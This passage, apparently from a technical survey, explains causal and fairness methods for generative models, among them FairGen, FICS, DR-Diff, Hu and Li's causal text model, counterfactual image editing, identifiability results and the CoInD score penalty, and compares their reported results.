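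Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, avoid most of this waste by changing which noise goes into a trained GAN. Their method, which later papers call FairGen, assumes that a flat boundary in the space of noise vectors separates, say, the vectors that produce men from those that produce women. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary. They draw a random z and compute

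z′ = z − (n·z)n + αn.

The second term moves z onto the boundary, and the third moves it a distance α to the desired side. An attribute classifier then checks the generated images, and the method drops any vectors that still produce the wrong group. Finally, the method fits a Gaussian mixture to each group's remaining vectors and draws new noise from each mixture equally often.

They applied this to StyleGAN2, trained on the FFHQ portrait dataset, and measured how far the groups were from equal shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. For the four combinations of gender and eyeglasses, it was 0.22 in the training data, 0.28 in the GAN's ordinary output and 0.001 with the new noise. To control several attributes at once, the method needs their boundaries to be nearly perpendicular. Otherwise, moving a vector towards "man" would also change whether the person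 wears glasses. They found that the boundaries were nearly perpendicular for the attributes they tried.

GANs train on noise drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution, so the new noise can fall in regions that were rarely sampled during training. Nam and colleagues blame this for the lower quality of some FairGen images.

### FICS: rebalancing and filtering together

Nam and colleagues combine both approaches in fairness intervention with corrective sampling (FICS). The intervention makes the generator produce more of the rare group during training, and the corrective sampling filters its outputs afterwards. The three versions of FICS differ in how much is known about the sensitive attribute.

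The version of FICS that needs no labels uses the mistakes of a biased classifier. A classifier that learned hair colour from CelebA partly relies on gender, so it has more trouble with blond men than with blond women. Among generated blonds, a loss at the 20th percentile for men was at about the 70th percentile for everybody. FICS therefore adds a small term to the generator's loss that rewards blond images which the classifier mistakes for non-blond ones.

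This term could distort the images, so FICS then filters them to match the training distribution. An ideal GAN discriminator outputs D = p_data/(p_data + p_gen), so D/(1 − D) estimates the ratio p_data/p_gen that rejection sampling uses.

With BigGAN on CelebA, the share of men among generated blonds rose from 3.97% to 6.13%, compared with the evaluation classifier's estimate of 5.85% for the real blond portraits. Intra-FID for "blond" improved from 1.86 to 1.78. For "wearing lipstick", however, the share of men rose only from 0.28% to 0.33%. The true share in the data is 0.58%, which the classifier estimates as 0.80%. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds over land rose from 5.52% to 6.75%, still below the classifier's estimate of 8.72% for the real pictures.

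Even a perfect result here would only undo the amplification, leaving the association between hair colour and gender that is already in the data. Making the two independent requires information about the sensitive attribute or a reference set.

**Weak labels.** The developer has 4,000 reference images with the target share of men, but no gender labels. FICS estimates density ratios with a classifier, as Choi and colleagues do, but uses them to sample training images rather than to weight the loss. It then trains a second discriminator to compare generated images with the reference set, and uses that comparison to filter the outputs.

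In the version with partial labels, 4,000 images have gender labels. An attribute classifier learns from these and the unlabelled images, then labels the rest of the dataset. FICS draws each training image with probability inversely proportional to the size of its group, so blond men, blond women, other men and other women all appear equally often. This differs from the weight p(y)p(a)/p(y,a), which would make men 42% of each hair-colour group, matching their overall share in CelebA. The filter first restores the original distribution for each request, then uses the predicted gender to reach the target shares.

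The results for a target of 50% men among the blonds were as follows. Lower fair Intra-FID is better.

| Method | Gender information | Men among blonds | Fair Intra-FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional GAN | None | 3.97% | 13.16 |
| Choi and colleagues | Reference set | 18.34% | 10.70 |
| FICS | Reference set | 27.04% | 10.24 |
| FairGen | 4,000 labels | 49.76% | 11.98 |
| FICS | 4,000 labels | 47.11% | 11.68 |

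FairGen is closer to the nominal target of 50% men, but its images score slightly worse, and its advantage on the shares is doubtful. The evaluation classifier finds only 47.15% men in a reference set that is exactly half male, so FICS's 47.11% is almost a perfect match, and FairGen has probably overshot to about 53%. With a target of 30%, FairGen's 29.54% is closer than FICS's 25.72% to both the target and the classifier's figure for the reference set, 28.60%. The difference in quality is larger at this target, with scores of 12.71 for FairGen and 10.56 for FICS.

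The two methods that use a reference set have the best quality scores even though they produce far too few men. Their scores may benefit from their having been trained directly to resemble the reference images. Ranking these methods by fair Intra-FID alone would be a mistake.

Nam and colleagues also tested each half of the partial-label version separately. The training step alone gave 18.23% men and a fair Intra-FID of 12.30, and filtering alone gave 38.49% and 12.91. Filtering therefore raised the share of men more than the training step did, but improved quality less. Filtering alone probably fell short because, when only 4% of the unfiltered images show men, the filter lets through many women whom its classifier mistakes for men.

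Without the filter, the generator returned 18% men. It would have returned 50% if it had fitted the resampled data perfectly, so balanced sampling evidently wasn't enough to make this GAN learn the rare group properly. FICS takes about 1.6 times as long to train as the plain model, and the filter adds computation for every image.

### When the model receives both attributes

So far, the generator has received only the requested attribute y, but it could also take the sensitive attribute a as an input. To answer the request "blond", the developer would draw a from the target distribution and generate an image from p(x|y,a). This applies the adjustment formula directly, and the outputs have the target shares of a if the model follows both inputs.

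A diffusion model that receives only "blond" has to predict noise for both men and women, so its best prediction is an average over the two groups, and changing their weights changes this average. If the model also receives "man", its best prediction depends only on blond men. Giving them a weight of 3 multiplies every loss for that combination by 3 and leaves the best prediction the same, just as Kim's weights had no effect on their own. The weights then only influence how much of the model's limited capacity and training goes to each combination. Clipping them therefore doesn't pull the shares away from the target, unlike in the 38.8% example.

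This doesn't make the rare group easy to learn. Nam and colleagues considered giving both attributes to a GAN, but noted that such a model is hard to train when one combination of the attributes is scarce.

DR-Diff, the method that Sakurai and Yamanishi proposed in 2026, works with models of this type. It fine-tunes a diffusion model that has already learned from the biased data, to avoid the cost of training a new one for every target. Let ε be the noise that was added to an example, and ε_base the original model's prediction of it. The fine-tuned model learns to predict the pseudo-target

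ε̃ = ε_base + η r(y,a) (ε − ε_base),

where η is a step size. With η = 1 and a weight of 1, this is simply the true noise. With a higher weight, the pseudo-target overshoots the true noise, so the first updates push the model hardest on rare combinations, exactly as a weighted loss would.

The overshoot has to stay within limits. If the fine-tuned model learns the pseudo-target perfectly, its error for a given combination is the original model's error multiplied by 1 − ηr, which is smaller than before only if ηr is between 0 and 2. Sakurai and Yamanishi set η to 1 and clip the weights at 1.9 to satisfy this.

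Applying this to the portraits shows a weakness in the theory. The squared error for blond men, the rarest group, would quadruple with their full weight of 3. With the clipped weight of 1.9, it would fall by only 19%, compared with 84% for blond women and 95% for non-blond men. Giving every group a weight of 1 would remove the error completely, but that is ordinary training. The case for DR-Diff therefore depends on how it performs with limited data and brief fine-tuning, which only experiments can show.

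The experiments on artificial data are fairly encouraging. Sakurai and Yamanishi made two datasets of 5,000 examples with strongly correlated conditions, and tested the models on combinations with almost no training data. They measured the distance between generated and true samples, repeating this for five datasets of each kind with five training runs each. The median distances were:

| Model | Clusters | Spiral in 10 dimensions |
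|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

DR-Diff did about as well as weighted training from scratch, with 40 extra passes through the data instead of 100 to 200. There was little to improve on the clusters. On the spiral, the distance fell by 23%, but part of this may come from the additional training. Replacing the weights with random numbers between 0 and 1.9 still reduced the distance by about 8% from that experiment's baseline. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on using the right weights.

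DR-Diff also generated extra training data for two classifiers. One predicted whether law students in the LSAC dataset would pass the bar exam. The other detected toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, with each comment represented as a vector of 768 numbers. The extra data was meant to reduce the gap between groups in the false-positive rate, which for LSAC is the share of failing students predicted to pass. The comparison method, reweighing, trains the classifier directly with weights p(y)p(a)/p(y,a).

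| Gap in false-positive rate | Original | Reweighing | DR-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC, white and non-white students | 0.511 | 0.145 | 0.437 |
| Jigsaw, comments that do and don't mention Black people | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.046 |

Plain reweighing narrowed both gaps much more than DR-Diff did, but it made the classifiers perform considerably worse. On LSAC, the false-positive rate for non-white students rose from 0.385 to 0.990, so the classifier predicted that nearly all of them would pass, and its accuracy for them fell from 75.5% to 59.2%. With DR-Diff, accuracy for non-white students rose to 77.7%. On Jigsaw, the classifier originally caught 46.5% of toxic comments mentioning Black people, compared with 24.7% after reweighing and 40.3% with DR-Diff.

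These figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also don't isolate the effect of the pseudo-target. For every example that the original classifier got wrong, Sakurai and Yamanishi generated equal numbers of new examples with the true label and the opposite one. This balancing weakens the association between label and group whichever model generates the examples, and they did not try it with the original diffusion model.

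### Resampling the nuisance feature itself

Weights cannot help with a combination that never occurs in the training data, because there are no examples to weight. If the nuisance feature is easy to edit, one can create the missing examples instead. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) studies this for models that produce sound to match a video. The request is the video, which shows an event, such as a cup hitting the floor, and a nuisance appearance, such as the cup's colour. The sound should depend only on the event.

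In their simplest experiment, each of eight artificial events had its own appearance during training, so a model could predict the sound from either the event or its appearance. The model's error was 0.0010 when each event kept its usual appearance and 0.183 when they shuffled the appearances. They then gave each training example a second version with a random appearance and the same sound, which reduced the error on shuffled data to 0.0012. Penalising any difference between the predictions for the two versions worked about as well, with an error of 0.0011.

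The failure was severe only when the association was perfect. When event and appearance were linked in 95% of the training examples and independent in the rest, the ordinary model's error on shuffled data was 0.0026. This is encouraging for datasets with a few counterexamples, but the task was very simple and artificial, and BigGAN still produced too few blond men after training on 1,387 examples of them.

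Xu and colleagues found similar results with handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the models learned to produce a different tone for each digit. After the colours were shuffled, the ordinary model produced the right tone 16% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a model trained to ignore colour did so 93% of the time.

This approach requires knowing every nuisance feature and being able to change it without changing anything else. When four nuisance features each predicted the event perfectly, leaving just one unchanged preserved the whole shortcut. Recolouring a digit is easy, but changing the gender of a person in a photograph also changes much of the face.

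The evidence from a real generator is weaker. When Xu and colleagues turned 24 real videos grey, MMAudio produced a different type of sound in 62% of cases. But random noise of the same magnitude changed the type of sound in 60%, so the model seems sensitive to disturbances in general rather than to colour. Fine-tuning it to ignore recolouring reduced the effect of greying on a separate set of videos from 70.8% to 54.2%. The fine-tuning also made the model less sensitive to playing the video backwards, which can legitimately change the sound because it alters the motion.

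## Modelling the confounder to generate text and images under intervention

A developer can build the confounder into the generator and choose its value independently of the request, instead of reweighting the data or discarding outputs. This is easy if every training example is labelled with the confounder's value, and much harder if few are.

### When every example has a label

If all 1,000 portraits have gender labels, the developer can train the generator to model p(x|y,a), where y is hair colour and a is gender. For the request "blond", the developer draws a gender from p(a) rather than p(a|blond), and then a portrait from p(x|blond,a). This samples directly from the distribution given by the adjustment formula, so half of the blond portraits show men.

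If the user changes only the hair colour and keeps a and z fixed, a model that follows its inputs will keep the gender the same. Clothing and background may still change with the hair colour, because nobody labelled them.

When there are several sensitive attributes, the developer has to sample them jointly. Suppose half the people in the training data are men, a fifth of the men have beards and none of the women do. Sampling gender and beards separately would make 5% of the outputs bearded women, a combination that is absent from the training data.

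A developer can also correct a conditional model that someone has already trained. Hu and Li suggest this for language models but leave it to future work. If the sensitive attribute is visible in the output, their formula becomes

p(x|do(y)) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(y|a(x)).

The last factor equals the weight that rebalances the training data, so this applies the same correction to the outputs.

### When most of the labels are missing

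Hu and Li's causal model of text generation is for data in which the confounder is mostly unrecorded. In their graph, the confounder u influences both the requested attribute y and the text x, and y also influences x. A third arrow runs from u to a proxy, which is something measurable that carries information about u. In their experiments, the proxy is the attribute that should not follow from the request, such as whether a review is about a restaurant, so we can write it as a. The graph gives

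p(x,y,u,a) = p(u) p(y|u) p(a|u) p(x|y,u).

The confounder is a vector of numbers that the model has to infer. An encoder q estimates it from the text, the requested attribute and the proxy label, with a placeholder where the label is missing. A decoder then reconstructs the text from y and u. Both are based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Training maximises

E_q[log p(x|y,u) + λ₁ log p(y|u) + λ₂ log p(a|u)] − λ₃ KL(q(u|x,y,a) ‖ p(u)).

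The first three terms reward a vector u from which the model can recover the text, the requested attribute and, where available, the proxy label. The last term keeps the encoder's estimates close to a standard Gaussian. The whole objective is the usual one for a variational autoencoder plus the terms for y and a. Hu and Li argue that earlier autoencoders for text could not identify the causal effect of y, because they had hidden variables but no explicit confounder or proxy.

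To generate a text under do(y), Hu and Li draw u independently of y and then decode the two together. The vectors that the encoder produces for real texts don't follow the Gaussian exactly, so Hu and Li train a small GAN to imitate the vectors for the whole training set and draw u from the GAN.

They found that the basic objective alone can fail, so they added three losses. Each loss uses a rewritten text x′, which the decoder produces from a real text's u and the opposite attribute y′.

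- **The attribute loss** uses a classifier to check that x′ has the new attribute. Without it, the decoder may ignore y. A positive review already contains its sentiment, so the encoder can store the sentiment in u and the decoder can rebuild the review from u alone.
- The confounder loss requires the encoder to infer the same u from x′ as from the original text. This discourages the model from changing the subject of a review along with its sentiment.
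- **The proxy loss** requires the model to recover the original proxy label from the vector inferred for x′. It ties u to the feature that the labels describe, since otherwise u could stay constant while describing something else.

### Results on reviews and biographies

The first dataset contains Yelp reviews. The requested attribute is sentiment, and the type of business reviewed, restaurant or other, should not depend on it. In the training data, 90% of restaurant reviews are positive and 90% of the others are negative. Only 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews are labelled with the business type, and about 1,000 of these are negative restaurant reviews or positive reviews of other businesses.

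The second dataset consists of online biographies. Gender is the requested attribute, and occupation should not depend on it. Hu and Li merged the occupations into two groups, one including nurses and dietitians and the other including rappers and surgeons. Each group is associated with one gender, and 95% of the biographies fit this pairing. Of the 43,000 training examples, 3,000 have occupation labels, and only 150 of those don't fit the pairing.

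In the table, control is how often the generated texts had the requested attribute. Bias is how often the other attribute had the value usually associated with the requested one, so 50% means no association. Perplexity is lower when a separate language model assigns the words higher probability, which usually means the text is more fluent.

| Model | Yelp control | Yelp bias | Yelp perplexity | Biography control | Biography bias | Biography perplexity |
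|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1% | 78.7% | 50.4 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 17.0 |
| Conditional model with guessed labels | 80.3% | 78.9% | 50.8 | 93.3% | 72.3% | 18.5 |
| Causal model, attribute loss only | 91.1% | 89.2% | 54.1 | 97.3% | 70.1% | 29.4 |
| Full causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% | 51.3 | 99.2% | 62.4% | 32.0 |

The full model greatly reduces the association but does not remove it. On Yelp, the bias falls from 78.7% to 59.8%, which means that the gap between the two requests in their shares of restaurant reviews falls from 57.4 to 19.6 percentage points.

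The attribute loss alone made the Yelp bias worse. Hu and Li trained its classifier on the biased reviews, so it probably treats mentions of food as a sign of positive sentiment. A decoder trained to satisfy this classifier will write about restaurants whenever the requested sentiment is positive. Adding the confounder and proxy losses more than reversed this increase in bias.

The generated biographies became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 17 to 32, compared with 18 for real biographies. Most of the increase appeared with the attribute loss alone, so the losses that reduce the bias most directly are not the main cause. Some of it may also come from the unusual pairings of gender and occupation, since a language model trained on text in which most nurses are women will assign a lower probability to a biography of a male nurse.

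Correcting the 59.8% for the business classifier's errors on real reviews would give 64%, which is too high if the classifier is more accurate on generated text. Human raters found a bias of 56% on Yelp and 60% on the biographies, but they read only 100 texts from each model, so the Yelp figure is consistent with no association.

### What a poor proxy does

Guessing the missing labels instead of inferring u didn't reduce the bias on Yelp at all. Hu and Li tested this by training a classifier on the labelled examples, using it to label the rest and giving these labels to an ordinary language model.

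The portraits show why imperfect labels help so little. Suppose the gender labels are right for 80% of both men and women, whatever their hair colour. Of the 300 blond portraits, 90 then have the label "man", but only 40 of those show men. The other 210 have the label "woman", and 10 of them show men. Each label applies to half of the whole collection, so drawing the label independently of the request gives

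0.5 × 40/90 + 0.5 × 10/210 = 24.6% men

for "blond". The same calculation gives 59.4% men for "not blond". The gap between the two requests falls from 47.6 points to 34.8, so labels that are 80% accurate remove only about a quarter of the leakage. With 95% accuracy, a gap of 12.8 points remains.

The reason is that gender and hair colour are still related among portraits with the same label when some labels are wrong. Among the portraits labelled "man", the blond ones are still more likely to show women. Labels predicted by a classifier can be even worse, because the classifier may predict the type of business partly from the sentiment, which makes its errors depend on y.

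A proxy can also be accurate but incomplete. Hu and Li mention a restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes as confounders, but a label for the type of business gives little information about either. Their bias measure covers only the labelled attribute, so it can't show whether the model accounted for the other confounders.

### Rewriting a text as a counterfactual

The same model can also edit existing text, for example by turning a negative review into a positive one about the same meal. This task is called text attribute transfer. The model infers u from the original, switches y and decodes, following the three counterfactual steps.

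On the biased Yelp data, 77.0% of the causal model's rewritten reviews had the new sentiment, with a bias of 61.4%. Two earlier methods changed the sentiment in 44.1% and 35.3% of reviews, largely because they often returned the sentence unchanged. On standard data containing only restaurant reviews, the causal model changed the sentiment in 91.9% of cases, compared with 87.9% for the best earlier method.

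This procedure infers only part of the background. The vector u doesn't determine every word, and the decoder makes new random choices for the rest, so wording that has nothing to do with sentiment may change. Newer work on language models tries to hold those choices fixed as well. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, a 2025 paper, describes each token as a deterministic function of the text so far and some random noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) gives the formula, which it takes from Chatzi and colleagues. For every token v in the vocabulary, draw a number U_v from a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and choose

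the token v with the largest log p(v | text so far) + U_v.

Each token is then sampled with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Changing the prompt while keeping all the U_v the same generates the counterfactual. A token chosen the first time can be replaced only by one whose probability has grown relative to its own, so small changes in the probabilities leave most of the text unchanged. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) similarly aims to generate a version of a student essay that would receive a different score but remains close to the original.

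### Editing images with a causal model of their attributes

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, proposed an early method for images called ImageCFGen. It requires a photograph x and labels v for its attributes, such as age and hair colour. An encoder E compresses the photograph into a vector z, which should contain everything that the labels leave out. A causal model of the attributes then works out which labels change. For example, if the graph has an arrow from age to grey hair, making the person older may also turn their hair grey, while dyeing the hair leaves the age alone. A generator G finally draws the new image from the old vector and the new labels v′:

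x′ = G(E(x,v), v′).

The encoder and generator train together against a discriminator, which receives images paired with their vectors and labels. Dash and colleagues then fine-tune the encoder so that G(E(x,v),v) looks more like the original photograph. The match is still imperfect, so they compare edited images with these reconstructions instead of the originals. Otherwise, poor reconstruction could account for a difference between the edited image and the original.

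They built the method to audit classifiers, and found that an attractiveness classifier trained on CelebA was biased with respect to pale skin. The audit needs counterfactuals because newly generated images of people with pale and dark skin would also differ in other ways.

A much stronger successor, *Causal-Adapter* (2025), uses Stable Diffusion without retraining it. Instead, it trains a smaller network to feed in the attributes, each through its own word-like vector in the prompt. An extra loss keeps the vectors for different attributes apart. To edit a photograph, the method recovers the noise that would generate it, updates the attributes according to a causal graph, and generates the image again.

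The simplest version of the method showed leakage when it added a beard to a woman, because it also gave her masculine facial features. The full version produced a woman with a beard. This is a single example, but the measurements on CelebA are also good. With no attribute changed, the output differed from the original by 0.017 on LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images, compared with 0.122 for the best older method. That older method, from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), was still slightly better at making the requested changes to age and baldness.

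*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recovering the noise is necessary by comparing it with a method that edits the photograph directly, using the difference between the model's predictions for the old and new attributes. Both methods used the same version of Stable Diffusion. Recovering the noise made the requested changes to beards and baldness more reliably, but the direct method kept the rest of the picture closer to the original.

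The same trade-off appeared on brain scans, where the task was to enlarge the fluid-filled ventricles. Recovering the noise produced 82.1% of the requested enlargement, compared with 46.8% for the direct method. But after the ventricles were enlarged and then restored, the scan was at an LPIPS distance of 0.43 from the original with noise recovery and only 0.05 with the direct method. For someone who wants to change the hair and keep the person the same, the direct method looks safer, provided it makes the edit at all.

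### Why data can't settle an individual counterfactual

An edited photograph can look convincing without showing what would really have happened. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that image counterfactuals are not identifiable from data, even when the causal graph is known. This means that models can fit the same data and satisfy the same assumptions but give different answers.

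In their main example, 40% of the older people in a collection of portraits have grey hair, and 20% of the younger ones do. Take a young man without grey hair. What is the probability that he would have had grey hair if he had been older? Three models fit the portraits equally well:

- If a separate random draw decides whether a person has grey hair at each age, his hair now reveals nothing about the other draw, and the answer is 40%.
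- If age doesn't affect hair at all, and an unobserved common cause explains the correlation, the answer is 0%.
- If some people are grey at any age and others turn grey only when older, the answer is 25%.

The first and third models have the same graph, and the second has a different one. Knowing the graph therefore rules out the 0% but still leaves a range. Of 100 people, 20 would be grey if young and 40 would be grey if older, so between 20 and 40 would be grey only if older. They are among the 80 who would not be grey if young, so the answer lies between 20/80 and 40/80, or 25% and 50%.

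Adding the assumption that growing older never removes grey hair gives exactly 25%. This assumption, called monotonicity, is plausible for hair, but we can't confirm it from the portraits because nobody appears in them at two ages with everything else equal. Pan and Bareinboim propose the less ambitious goal of listing the features one cares about and keeping their counterfactual probabilities within the range that the data and graph allow.

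Monotonicity is harder to state for a whole image. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that counterfactuals are identifiable for a monotone mechanism with a single noise variable, and gives a general counterexample for mechanisms with several. Making the generator invertible, so that each image corresponds to exactly one noise vector, doesn't solve the problem. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, point out that rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution. A generator that rotates the noise for "blond" but not for "not blond" therefore produces the same distribution of images for each request as one that never rotates it, but pairs the "blond" images with different "not blond" images.

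De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the generator to use optimal transport, which turns noise into images with the least total squared movement. This gives a unique mapping that generalises monotonicity to many dimensions. Their basic result also assumes no unobserved confounding. The condition has to hold during training, so developers can't add it to a finished generator such as Stable Diffusion, according to Vishnubhatla and colleagues. Even when the condition holds, it makes the answer unique only within the model, and a collection of portraits doesn't show whether real faces follow the same rule.

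For generated text, the choice of sampling method matters in the same way. Suppose a language model writes a biography and chooses among three occupations:

| Requested gender | Nurse | Teacher | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Man | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose the model wrote "teacher" for a woman, and we change the request to "man" but keep the same noise. Under the Gumbel method, the word stays "teacher" 77% of the time and otherwise becomes "engineer". Another common method draws one number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities of the words in order until the total exceeds it. For a woman, numbers from 0.5 to 0.8 give "teacher". For a man, those numbers all give "engineer", so the word always changes. Both methods produce the same distribution of words for each request, and each result is a correct counterfactual for a generator that uses that method.

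Researchers can at least check some properties that every valid counterfactual must have. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses three. Changing nothing should return the original image (composition), undoing a change should restore the original (reversibility), and the new image should have the requested attribute (effectiveness). Many bad editors fail these checks, but an editor that turns every blond man into a dark-haired woman and back would pass all three.

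Checking for the requested attribute and measuring how much the image changed from the original can both miss failures. Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained a small model from scratch that returned similar faces for many different photographs, and neither test revealed the problem.

### What a wrong graph does

An error in the graph can make the method change too much or too little. In Pan and Bareinboim's portraits, the older people are mostly men and the younger ones mostly women. Age and gender don't affect each other, but an editor that treats the correlation as an effect of age may turn a woman into a man when the user makes her older. If the graph has no arrow from age to hair, the editor changes too little, and making a person older never turns their hair grey.

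The same problem arises when generating new images. A developer who mistakes grey hair for a confounder will sample it independently of the requested age. In those portraits, 40% of older people have grey hair, compared with 32% of people overall, so only 32% of the older people in the generated images will have it. The adjustment formula then removes part of the effect that the user asked for. Sampling from the formula is therefore safe only if the requested attribute doesn't influence the one being sampled, or if the developer wants to remove that dependence anyway.

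*Causal-Adapter* measured the cost of a wrong graph on artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. Moving the light should change the shadow and leave the pendulum where it is. The errors after moving the light were:

| Graph | Error in pendulum angle | Error in shadow length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.235 |
| One incorrect arrow | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.051 |

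Without a graph, moving the light sometimes moved the pendulum too, because the two are correlated in the training pictures. The incorrect graph mostly prevented this but doubled the error in the shadow's length. The correct shadow can be calculated from physics, but there is no such reference for portraits.

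## Penalising dependence between attributes during training

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what training rewards. An ordinary model minimises its error on the training examples. A penalised model minimises

error on the training examples + λ × dependence between the attributes,

where the second term is zero only if the attributes are independent, and λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for that. But attributes can be independent in more than one sense, and a penalty for one kind of dependence may leave the leakage in place.

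### A penalty on scores

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, developed such a penalty for diffusion models. It uses the score, the direction of rising probability that Kim and colleagues also corrected. Formally, this is the gradient of the log-density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x).

A network that predicts the noise in an image has in effect learned the score, because the score is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative factor that depends on the noise level.

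The derivation starts from an assumption. Once we have seen the image, learning one attribute should tell us nothing more about the other:

p(y,a|x) = p(y|x) p(a|x).

Applying Bayes' rule to each of the three probabilities gives

p(x|y,a) = [p(x|y) p(x|a) / p(x)] × [p(y) p(a) / p(y,a)].

The last bracket is the weight that rebalances the training data. It doesn't contain x, so it disappears when we take the logarithm and then the gradient:

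s(x|y,a) = s(x|y) + s(x|a) − s(x).

CoInD penalises departures from this equation. The penalty is the average over noisy training images of

‖s(x|y,a) − s(x|y) − s(x|a) + s(x)‖².

For blond men, s(x|y,a) is the direction that makes a noisy picture more like a portrait of a blond man. The term s(x|y) points towards blond people of any gender, s(x|a) towards men with any hair colour, and s(x) towards portraits in general. The penalty is zero if s(x|y,a) − s(x|a) equals s(x|y) − s(x). Adding "blond" to the request then changes the picture in the same way whether or not the request already includes "man". In a model with leakage, "blond" on its own also pushes the face towards looking female.

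A single network can provide all four scores. As is common in diffusion training, CoInD replaces each label with a blank 20% of the time, so the network learns to work with both labels, either one or neither. If there are more than two attributes, CoInD picks a random pair at each training step, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of attributes.

The choice of λ matters because a model can reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring its labels, which makes all four scores equal. Gaudi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with λ and then fell for this reason. They suggest training an ordinary model first, then setting λ to the ratio of its error to its penalty.

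### Coloured digits

The main experiment used handwritten digits in ten colours, with three versions of the training data. In the uniform version, all 100 combinations of digit and colour were equally common. In the uneven version, each digit had two favoured colours, which each made up about 25% of its images, and the other eight each made up about 6.25%. In the incomplete version, the digits appeared only in their favoured colours, so 81 of the 100 combinations were missing.

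Gaudi and colleagues measured how far p(y,a|x) was from p(y|x)p(a|x) in each trained model. They estimated these probabilities by checking which labels let the model predict the noise most accurately. They also generated images by adding the separate scores for a digit and a colour, and used classifiers to check whether both were correct. For the incomplete data, they tested only the missing combinations.

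| Training data | Divergence, ordinary model | Divergence, CoInD | Correct, ordinary model | Correct, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.16 | 0.10 | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| Uneven | 0.30 | 0.15 | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| Incomplete | 2.75 | 1.17 | 7.40% | 52.38% |

They call the divergence a Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that measure can't exceed 1 bit, so these values must be on some other scale. Only comparisons between them are informative.

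The 52.38% is an average, and CoInD drew some missing combinations correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never. Accuracy also depends on the exact form of the loss. A model trained on the bound from CoInD's theory, which contains the square roots of the error and the penalty, got only 23.44% right. The penalty also helped when the model received both labels at once instead of adding separate scores, raising accuracy on the missing combinations from 33.14% to 68.82%.

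Unlike weights, a penalty can help even where positivity fails. Gaudi and colleagues explain why, using four round clusters of points centred on (−1,−1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (1,1). The training data lacks the last cluster. If the equation for the scores holds, the missing score must be

s(x|1,1) = s(x|1,−1) + s(x|−1,1) − s(x|−1,−1).

The score of a round cluster points towards its centre, so combining the scores of the three known clusters gives the correct centre for the missing one, (1,−1) + (−1,1) − (−1,−1) = (1,1). Combining an ordinary model's scores in this way put the new points between two of the known clusters instead of around (1,1). The same arithmetic gives the score for blond men by adding the scores for blond women and dark-haired men and subtracting the score for dark-haired women.

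### Independence given the image and independence across outputs

So far, the user has specified both attributes. Leakage concerns users who specify only one. Preventing it requires the independence criterion to hold across the outputs, which is a different property from independence given the image.

Suppose that anyone can read hair colour and gender off each of the 1,000 portraits without error. For a portrait of a blond man, p(blond|x), p(man|x) and p(blond, man|x) are then all 1, so the attributes are independent given the image, as they are for every other portrait. Yet men make up 16.7% of the blond people and 64.3% of the others. A generator that reproduces this collection perfectly therefore satisfies independence given the image but keeps all of the original leakage.

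Conversely, two attributes that are independent across pictures may not be independent given a particular picture. For example, if we toss two fair coins and draw a picture that shows only whether they match, the coins are independent across pictures. But once we have seen the picture, knowing how one coin landed tells us how the other did.

CoInD can still reduce leakage because its penalty applies to noisy images, in which the attributes are harder to read. If noise hides a portrait completely, we can judge its attributes only from the overall shares. Blond men make up 5% of the portraits, whereas independence would require 30% × 50% = 15%. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) similarly notes that adding scores gives a biased result, since attributes are generally not independent given a noisy image. The penalty has its effect at intermediate noise levels. The four true scores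 are identical for a clean portrait with legible attributes, so they cancel, and they also cancel for pure noise.

Even a penalty of zero at every noise level would not guarantee that the attributes are independent across outputs. A network could keep the scores s(x|y), s(x|a) and s(x) of the fitted generator and compute s(x|y,a) from them with CoInD's equation. The penalty would then be zero, but the request "blond" uses only s(x|y), so 16.7% of the resulting images would still show men.

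The other part of the loss discourages this solution, because s(x|y,a) also has to fit the real portraits of blond men. But the same part also trains s(x|y) on the blond portraits, only a sixth of which show men. The two parts of the loss therefore conflict, and the shares of men and women in the outputs depend on the balance between them and can only be found by counting.

Gaudi and colleagues did this for one request. They trained models on the uneven digits, asked for a "4" without specifying a colour, and measured the entropy of the colours. The ordinary model reached 1.71 bits and CoInD reached 2.63, out of a maximum of 3.32 for ten colours. This large improvement is the most direct evidence that the penalty reduces leakage.

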